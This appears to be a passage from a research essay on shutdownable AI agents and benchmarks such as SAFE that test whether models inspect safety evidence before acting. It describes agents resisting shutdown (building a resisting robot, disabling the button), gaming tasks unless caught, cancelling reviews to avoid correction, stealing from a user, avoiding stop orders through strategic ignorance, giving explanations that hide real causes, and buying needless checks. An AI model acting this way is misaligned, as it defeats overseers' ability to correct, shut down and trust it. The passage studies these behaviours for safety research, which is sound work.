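Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between "same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer one two-step life to another, but it has no preference between a two-step life and a five-step one, however good or bad either is. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so having no preference means choosing at random. Developers train this by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly picking the same length. They also prevent it from seeing or remembering the lengths it picked before, because it could otherwise alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random.

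An agent at work will usually be choosing between gambles, in which each option makes some lengths more likely than others. Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Someone with no preference among the flavors on an ice cream shop's prize wheel wouldn't bribe the seller to favor one. With some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent will choose the option X with the highest value of:

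Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ)

Here Xₗ is what the option leads to if the life has length l, and uₗ is the expected utility of that result. Unlike an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, this agent doesn't multiply each term by the probability of that length.

The coding agent scores the cleanup 6 for a life that ends tonight and 6 for a longer one, for a total of 12. It scores the migration 0 and 10, for a total of 10, so it does the cleanup. Disabling the button would only make the longer life more likely, which adds nothing to the total, so the agent won't give up any points to do it. The same reasoning applies to an agent that cares only about making paperclips, so developers can make an agent accept shutdown without getting its goal right.

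Thornley's argument does not cover whether an agent should give something up to learn about a shutdown, but the rule implies an answer. A report that a shutdown is 99% likely changes only the probabilities of the two lengths. The totals are still 12 and 10, and the agent does the cleanup whatever it reads in the report, so it should give up nothing to get it.

This inference could fail if a report made the agent completely certain of the timing, because that would remove one length from the sum, which might change the agent's choice. But Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero. The inference could also fail if a report revealed more than the timing. If the overseers plan the shutdown because they are scrapping the database, both jobs are a waste of effort even in a long life, and the agent would gain by learning that.

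The inference also assumes that the agent makes a fresh choice after reading the report. Suppose it could instead commit in advance to doing the cleanup if the report predicts a shutdown and the migration otherwise. If the report is almost always right, this plan scores nearly 6 + 10 = 16, and the agent would give up almost 2 to get the report, as an ordinary agent would. Thornley wants these agents to be able to make plans and stick to them so that they avoid series of trades that would leave them worse off. An assessor would have to test whether an agent with that ability also uses it to act on news about shutdown.

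Advance commitments can also lead this agent to manage the news. In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only after a lucky coin toss. The agent would build the robot if it were free but not if it cost $1, and the break-even price is about $0.42. Thornley expects such schemes to be rare because they use up resources, and easy to spot because the agent would choose the cheapest version and make no effort to hide it.

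### Agents that lose by learning their goal

The agents in Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, have a reason to avoid learning their own goals. An "oblivious agent" has a hidden goal, and its score is:

score = (how well it meets the hidden goal) − (how much it knows about the hidden goal)

The agent can submit a possible outcome and get back that outcome's hidden score, but it can't inspect the function that produces the score. It forgets the score of whatever outcome it chooses, and it can't delete anything else from its memory. The agent doesn't try to work out the goal because doing so would permanently lower its score.

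The design is meant to work by making the agent want to avoid correction. A correction tells the agent something about what it did wrong, and the agent loses points for learning it. To avoid this, it tries to predict what the designers want and do that. Suppose gaming the task scores 10 points on the hidden goal, doing it honestly scores 6, and a correction subtracts 5 points. If the designers are sure to notice the gaming, it is worth only 5, so the agent works honestly. Garcia argues that this holds whatever the hidden goal is, and that the design should work better as agents get better at modeling people.

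The designers may not notice, though. If the penalty for being corrected is 5, gaming benefits the agent unless the chance of being caught is at least 80%. Garcia proposes making the penalty so large that deception is worthwhile only if the agent is certain of success. At a penalty of 100, a 4% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. But a larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to avoid correction. At that penalty, if there is a 10% chance that a reviewer will explain a mistake to the agent, it would accept a loss of up to 10 to cancel the review.

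Such an agent misses the feedback that would be most useful to its overseers. It has a reason not to ask whether the company wants the records deleted, and not to read a note saying that it deleted the wrong ones. The design needs the agent to study its designers, and the agent would learn more about its hidden goal this way the closer that goal is to what they want. Garcia concedes that the agent might try to change its designers' intentions instead of following them. No experiments have tested the proposal, and Garcia is unsure whether it could apply to language models.

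### When an agent follows shutdown instructions

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define what a design should achieve. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of leaving, open a new window after she tells it to stop, or make itself so indispensable that she can't afford to switch it off. They list three conditions that rule these out:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down whenever the human tells it to, including in situations where she would not normally do so.
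- **Vigilance.** The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to do worse by letting the agent continue.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of utility.

If all three conditions hold, the agent's expected value to the human is never negative. Vigilance depends on what she knows, so an agent that obeys every order can still fail the test by keeping her ignorant.

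Utility indifference achieves a weaker version, in which the agent obeys the orders it actually gets, if four assumptions hold. Making the agent indifferent must be enough to keep the human vigilant. Whatever the agent does first must leave it able to obey later. There must always be some chance that the human asks for a shutdown and some chance that she doesn't. Finally, shutdown must be harmless.

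The second assumption is serious because Soares and colleagues showed that the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to obey. If it were writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the compensating term cancels whatever the agent would lose by failing to shut them down.

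Carey and Everitt also suggest building the three conditions into the agent, so that it does its task as well as it can while always meeting them. It would then sacrifice any amount of performance for information it needed to meet them. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior above all else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. The definitions of vigilance and caution also refer to what the human really values, and developers who could specify that would have much less need for an off switch.

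### Broken safeguards and changed instructions

An agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down has no reason to look for ways around the shutdown button or to find out who can press it. This is an advantage over an agent that wants to resist but can't. Soares and colleagues argue that designers have already made a mistake if their system searches for ways to defeat them, even if they expect the search to fail.

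The same lack of interest may keep the agent from noticing when a safeguard breaks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shutdown mechanism is faulty. Neither a utility-indifferent agent nor one with same-length preferences would use any resources to check it just to make itself easier to shut down. Armstrong notes that an indifferent agent might even dismantle the button if it needed the parts. Similarly, if the overseers adopt a new shutdown command and announce it in a policy file, an agent with no use for the news may never open the file and so keep listening for the old command.

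Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, handles broken safeguards better. The agent prepares for a world in which the human orders a shutdown and a world in which she doesn't, and ignores any influence it could have on which one occurs. If failing to shut down would lower its utility by 100, a 20% chance of a faulty mechanism lowers its expected utility in the first world by 20. It would give up as much as 20 in the second world to find and repair the fault. But it still has no reason to keep the human well informed.

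Designers can also make reporting faults part of the agent's ordinary task. Thornley's proposal allows almost any preferences between lives of the same length, so the agent could value a fault report at 2 in every life and file one whenever it loses less than 2 by doing the work. This covers only the faults that designers thought to reward the agent for reporting. Overseers of an agent that is indifferent to shutdown should therefore test the shutdown mechanism themselves.

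### What these designs cost in performance

Thorstad argues that some solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. His example is same-length preferences. He compares an agent with these preferences to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases he would be richer if he hadn't paid his taxes. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

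He illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button when the longer game offers more coins. An agent with same-length preferences chooses at random between the two lengths. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, this agent collects about 50 on average instead of 100. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind and found that they came close to the best possible score for usefulness. But that score compares each agent only with the best play for the length it ended up with, so it doesn't count the coins lost by stopping early.

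Thornley can answer that competent agents won't choose at random in deployment. An agent that gives every length some probability is always choosing between gambles over the same lengths, and the rule gives a definite answer for those choices. Such an agent can invest for the long term. Offered $1 today or $3 tomorrow if it is still running, it scores the first at 1 + 1 = 2 and the second at 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits. It will also pay to avoid accidents such as being hit by a car, since these don't count as shutdowns.

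Another of Thornley's examples shows that the tax evader's mistake remains. An agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will make another $100 if it is still running the next day. The chance of shutdown before then is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. The agent scores each option by adding the total it would make if shut down to the total it would make if not, ignoring how likely each outcome is. Theft scores 2 + 102 = 104 and work scores 1 + 101 = 102, so the agent steals. The user ends up with about $3 on average instead of $100. The agent would pay nothing for a warning that theft leads to shutdown, because the warning would not change its choice.

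Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but replies that the agent at least lets its overseers shut it down. They can then retrain it to dislike stealing, and do the same for other reckless choices. This seems a good answer, though a weaker one for harm that overseers notice late or can't undo.

Whether the design is worth its drawbacks also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such measures. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments and experiments don't establish that agents would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defense, for agents that developers have failed both to align fully and to make reliably averse to resisting. On that view, developers accept many of the drawbacks as a safeguard in case the first two defenses fail. But the agent ignores the chance of shutdown in every choice it makes, so the drawbacks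 remain even if those defenses work.

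## Testing whether models look before they act

The steps so far let an assessor predict what information an agent will seek. For a language model, that prediction rests on guesses about what the model believes and values, so the assessor also has to offer the model some information and see whether the model takes it.

### How to set up a test

A test of information-seeking should leave the worrying fact out of the prompt and give the model an optional way to find it.

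The test should also record whether the model looks and, separately, how it responds to what it finds. Suppose the coding agent deletes protected records in 30 runs out of 100. It may not have read the retention rule in any of those 30 runs, or it may have read the rule each time and deleted the records anyway. A reminder to check the rule might help in the first case but would not help in the second.

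Changing one factor at a time shows what drives a model's choice. Zhang gave models stories whose two main versions differed in a single paragraph. A good test also includes a few changes that shouldn't affect the choice. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes 36 pairs of histories about working with a partner. The difference between the histories called for a different choice in 31 pairs but not in the other five, so a model that changed its choice in every pair would get those five wrong.

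Some checks in the test should not be worth running, because otherwise a model that runs every check will get a perfect score. It also helps to run a version that gives the model all the facts from the start, as *From Questions to Decisions* does. If the model still decides badly, asking better questions would not have been enough.

### The SAFE benchmark

Tafveez's study, published in September 2026, introduced a benchmark called SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation). Each scenario gives the model a job, such as clinical director or security lead, and an AI system to launch. The model can launch at once or inspect the safety evidence first. If it inspects, it sees a finding and then halts the launch, goes ahead, or goes ahead with a partial fix. As in the launch example, a success scores 100 points, a failure −150 and a halt 0.

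The scenarios cover healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. Within each field, Tafveez varied four things:

- **Probability.** The chance that inspecting reveals an issue is 10%, 40% or 70%.
- **Severity.** The prompt describes the issues found in similar projects. They range from a documentation error that affects nobody to bias against a protected group.
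- **Cost.** Inspecting costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project.
- **Presentation.** The evidence is a named report on offer, a named report that may be somewhere in the records, or a pile of background material.

This gives 5 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 900 scenarios. Four models each went through every scenario five times, for 18,000 runs. The table shows how often they inspected a named report when one was available.

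| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity had the biggest effect on how often models inspected, mostly between the low and medium levels. Higher prices also sharply reduced inspection for every model except Opus, which nearly always inspected. Probability had much less effect, and o3 inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%. Changing how the evidence was presented made no difference in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios, depending on the model and the comparison.

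The models that inspected most often were not the ones most likely to halt afterward. Opus halted after 53% of its inspections, compared with 71% for o3 and 74% for Sonnet. This may be partly because Opus inspected many scenarios with harmless issues, where halting would have been a mistake. When the finding called for a halt, Opus and Sonnet always halted, and GPT-5.5 halted in 94% of cases.

These percentages may not apply to the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. Chu and Huang's experiments, described below, include several of these models but test a different kind of checking.

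### Comparing the models with the 150p rule

A SAFE model can halt only if it inspects, so by the earlier calculation the evidence is worth 150p, where p is the chance of failure. This uses the chance of finding an issue as p, which assumes that every issue found would have caused a failed launch. If so, and leaving aside the mandatory review, a model that followed the rule would inspect at two of the four prices when p is 10% and at all four when p is 70%, an increase of 50 percentage points. The largest increase observed was Sonnet's, at 21 points.

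But a documentation error that affects nobody would not sink a launch. Let f be the chance that an issue, once present, would make the launch fail. After finding the issue, the model gets 0 if it halts and 100 − 250f on average if it goes ahead. The finding should therefore change its choice only if f is above 40%, and the evidence is then worth:

p × (250f − 100)

This is 150p if f is 1 but only 25p if f is 0.5, so even at a 70% chance of an issue the model should give up no more than 17.5 points for the evidence. If f is 0.4 or less, the evidence is worth nothing, however likely an issue is.

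So a model that thinks severe issues are more likely to make the launch fail should respond strongly to severity, and less to probability than the 150p rule implies. If medium and high-severity issues always cause failure and milder ones never do, the evidence is worthless in half the scenarios, and the expected increase between probabilities of 10% and 70% falls from 50 percentage points to 25. Sonnet's increase of 21 is close to that, while GPT-5.5's 14 and o3's 13 are still too low. Severity may also have mattered because the models cared about patients or customers for reasons that the points didn't capture.

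### Strategic ignorance in people

Tafveez's test for strategic ignorance builds on experiments with people. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a game in which one player, the dictator, decides what both players earn. Option A gives the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B gives them $5 each. When dictators could see these amounts, 74% chose B.

In another version, the dictator still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but the other player's payoffs of $1 from A and $5 from B might be swapped, which would make A better for both. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, at no charge, but about half didn't. When A did hurt the other player, only 37% of dictators chose B. Many people were apparently generous only when they couldn't avoid knowing how a selfish choice would affect the other player.

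Dictators might choose not to know because clicking a button takes a little effort and finding out delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both explanations by having dictators open one of two paper folders, whether or not they wanted to know. The study had only 54 students, half of them recipients, but the results were similar: 53% of dictators chose not to know, and the share choosing B fell from 78% to 22%.

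People may choose not to look for reasons other than wanting an excuse. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a version in which the dictator divided money between two other people. A dictator with nothing to gain needs no excuse for being selfish, so any remaining avoidance must have had another cause. Across studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler attributed at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game to people protecting their image. Laziness, inattention and confusion may explain much of the rest.

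An excuse also works better if there is an innocent explanation for not looking. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, argue that the effect depends on situations that make a person's intentions hard to infer, such as when she might just have been short of time. If getting evidence uses up resources, a model could have the same kind of excuse. A test for strategic ignorance therefore has to separate the effect of using those resources from the effect of the duties that knowledge brings.

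### Is it the price or the duty?

Tafveez tested whether models look before they act in 50 scenarios, many of them chosen because models had often skipped the evidence in them. Models lost either 0 or 60 points for reading the records. In some versions, a model that found a problem had to fix it before launch, and in some of those it was also told in the prompt that doing so might delay or cancel the project.

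| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, duty that may cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

Every model inspected far less often when reading had a price. When reading was free, the duty had no effect on GPT-5.5 or Opus, and it deterred o3 and Sonnet mainly when a sentence warned that the launch could be delayed or cancelled. Without that sentence, o3 inspected in 86% of runs and Sonnet in 96%.

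When inspecting the records meant losing 60 points, adding the duty and the threat of cancellation raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to 55% and Opus's from 72% to 96%. A model that avoided knowledge to escape a duty should, by contrast, inspect less often when inspecting creates one. Tafveez suggests that the language of duty may have made inspection look like part of the procedure instead of optional. This would also explain why GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet nearly always inspected in the main benchmark when doing so triggered a mandatory review.

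o3 is a partial exception. The duty alone lowered its rate by 14 percentage points. Tafveez also took 25 cases in which o3 had skipped records that came with a duty, and removed the duty. o3 then inspected in 64% of them. The same change affected 8% of Sonnet's cases and none of GPT-5.5's, and Opus had no such cases to change.

o3 may only have been trying to maximize its points. It gains nothing by finding an issue too minor to stop the launch, and a duty that cancels the project turns a likely 100 points into 0. Tafveez attributes most of the drop to the threatened payoff, not the duty itself. The difference matters less to overseers, since in both cases the model leaves the records closed because they might stop the launch.

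The evidence against strategic ignorance is also weaker than it looks, because SAFE gives models a selfish reason to inspect that the dictators didn't have. The model loses 150 points if a launch fails, while a dictator loses nothing when the other player does badly. A closer copy of the dictator game would give the model 100 points for any launch and harm only the users if it failed. Following Exley and Kessler's method, a second, otherwise identical version would give those points to someone else. If the model inspected much more often in the second version, it was probably avoiding the evidence in the first to protect its own score.

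### Where stated reasons and real causes part

The models explained each choice in a few sentences, and another language model sorted the explanations into categories. It classed at least 92% of the reasons for inspecting and 99% of the reasons for skipping as weighing costs against benefits. None of the explanations for skipping expressed a preference for not knowing. Opus and o3 gave the same kind of reason even though one inspected about twice as often as the other.

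When a model skipped an inspection, the sorting procedure first checked for a preference for ignorance, so cases that showed one could not have been put in a broader category instead. But the prompts were full of numbers, which encourages numerical explanations, and a model may have motives it doesn't state.

To find what actually caused models to skip looking before they acted, Tafveez took scenarios where a model had decided to skip, changed one thing in the scenario and asked the model again. The ranges in the table run from the least affected model to the most affected.

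| Change to the scenario | Decisions that switched to inspecting | New explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Price removed | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Severity raised | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Chance of an issue raised to 70% | 9–66% | 92–97% for Sonnet |
| Background material presented as a possible report | 48–80% | 20–68% |

Price and severity affected both the models' decisions and their explanations. Sonnet almost always mentioned the higher probability but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Telling a model that the records might contain a named report was a change in presentation that gave it no new information about the risk, but this often changed its decision without appearing in its explanation.

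Tafveez picked these cases because the change might matter in them, so the percentages show what can alter a decision, not how often it does. The presentation results, for example, come from 25 cases per model that had already seemed sensitive to presentation. Even so, an overseer who read only the explanations would have overestimated the role of probability and often missed the effect of presentation.

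The models' explanations were also only partly useful for understanding how they responded after looking. When models launched with a partial fix, the sorting model judged 94% of o3's proposed fixes too vague to check, compared with 91% of GPT-5.5's, 64% of Opus's and 20% of Sonnet's. It classed nearly all the reasons for launching without a fix as "rationalization", but that label also covered accurate statements, such as that a mislabeled setting in the documentation harms nobody. Two people who classified a sample of these later explanations agreed with each other in 82% of cases, and one of them agreed with the sorting model in only 68%.

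### Paying for checks that can't change the decision

Language models can look too much as well as too little. Zhang cites a 2026 paper by Seunghan Lee and co-authors, *Not all information is worth asking for*, which found that models also spend resources on checks that cannot change their decision.

Opus 4.8 probably did this in SAFE. It inspected in 85% of runs at negligible severity, where the prompt had already described the likely issues as needing no fix before launch. Inspecting lost Opus points at only three of the five penalty settings. Even if Opus always inspected at the other two, it must have inspected in at least three quarters of the runs where doing so lost points.

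Chu and Huang found the same habit in newer models. In one group of 74 tasks, a model worked with two partners and could pay to test one of them before starting. The test was not worth the fee in 32 of these tasks, but six of the seven models often bought it anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, of which 61 had no value and the other 47 were worth less than the fee. In one task, six models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered their expected losses by only 0.046.

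Models also sometimes skipped useful tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 tests worth running, and Qwen3.8 27B skipped 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception. It made the best choice at every stage in 97% of the benchmark's 324 tasks, so current models can make these choices well.

Better beliefs alone would not correct the others. In separate tasks, Chu and Huang told the models exactly how likely each partner was to be reliable. Haiku then corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

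The number of checks a model makes is a poor measure of how well it looks for information. Sonnet 5 was tested on seven kinds of task, each in two versions. In one version, the model could buy an audit of a partner. Sonnet bought the right audit all seven times, so a test that only counted audits would have rated it highly. In the other version, it could learn the same thing by dividing the work so that each partner's results were visible, at a slightly higher initial cost. Sonnet chose the cheaper, less informative division all seven times.

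An agent that checks everything may look safe, but its unnecessary checks waste its overseers' resources. Before telling it to check less, they need to know whether it can tell useful checks from useless ones. If it can't, it may drop useful ones.

### What these tests can't show

SAFE tells the model that there is evidence to inspect, what inspecting it costs and how often doing so reveals a problem. A deployed agent has to notice for itself that it is missing information. In the security incidents that Anthropic assessed, no prompt offered the models the option of checking whether the systems around them were real.

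Each SAFE scenario also contains at most two decisions, so SAFE can't show whether an agent becomes less willing to look after hours of work on a plan. A model may also inspect because the prompt looks like a safety test that rewards inspecting. The effect of severity is hard to interpret because only the high level involves discrimination and legal exposure, so models may have reacted to the kind of harm as well as the amount.

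The benchmark covers one kind of oversight-relevant information, whether the planned act is safe. A model that always reads a product's safety audit might still avoid asking what its supervisors want, or work hard to find out how they grade it. SAFE also doesn't test how a model behaves when the information concerns its own shutdown, because a bad finding can cancel the project but doesn't stop the model from running.

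An assessor could test interest in shutdown with the coding agent's choice from earlier. The cleanup is worth 6, and the migration is worth 10 if the agent is still running tomorrow. The agent can pay 1 point to learn whether its overseers will shut it down tonight, which it thinks is 50% likely. In a matching version, the threat is an equally likely power cut. For choosing between the jobs, the news is worth 2 points in both versions, so the assessor can compare what the agent will pay:

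- An ordinary expected-utility maximizer that can't influence either event should pay up to 2 points in both versions.
- A utility-indifferent agent, or one with same-length preferences, should pay for news of the power cut but not for news of the shutdown.
- An agent that pays more for news of the shutdown probably wants it for something besides choosing a job.

As in SAFE, the assessor should record separately what the agent does with the answer. The agent might pick the job that suits the schedule or try to disable the button.

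Avoidance needs a different test, because an agent can obey a stop order only if it knows about the order. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job and has an unread message from its supervisor, with a 30% chance that the message tells it to stop. If the agent always obeys orders it has read but cares only about points, opening the message lowers its expected score by 3 points. In a matching version, there is instead a 30% chance that the message says the job has become impossible. Leaving that message unread doesn't save any points, because an agent with an impossible job can't earn them whether or not it reads the message. If the agent opens the message less often when it might contain a stop order, it is probably avoiding the order.
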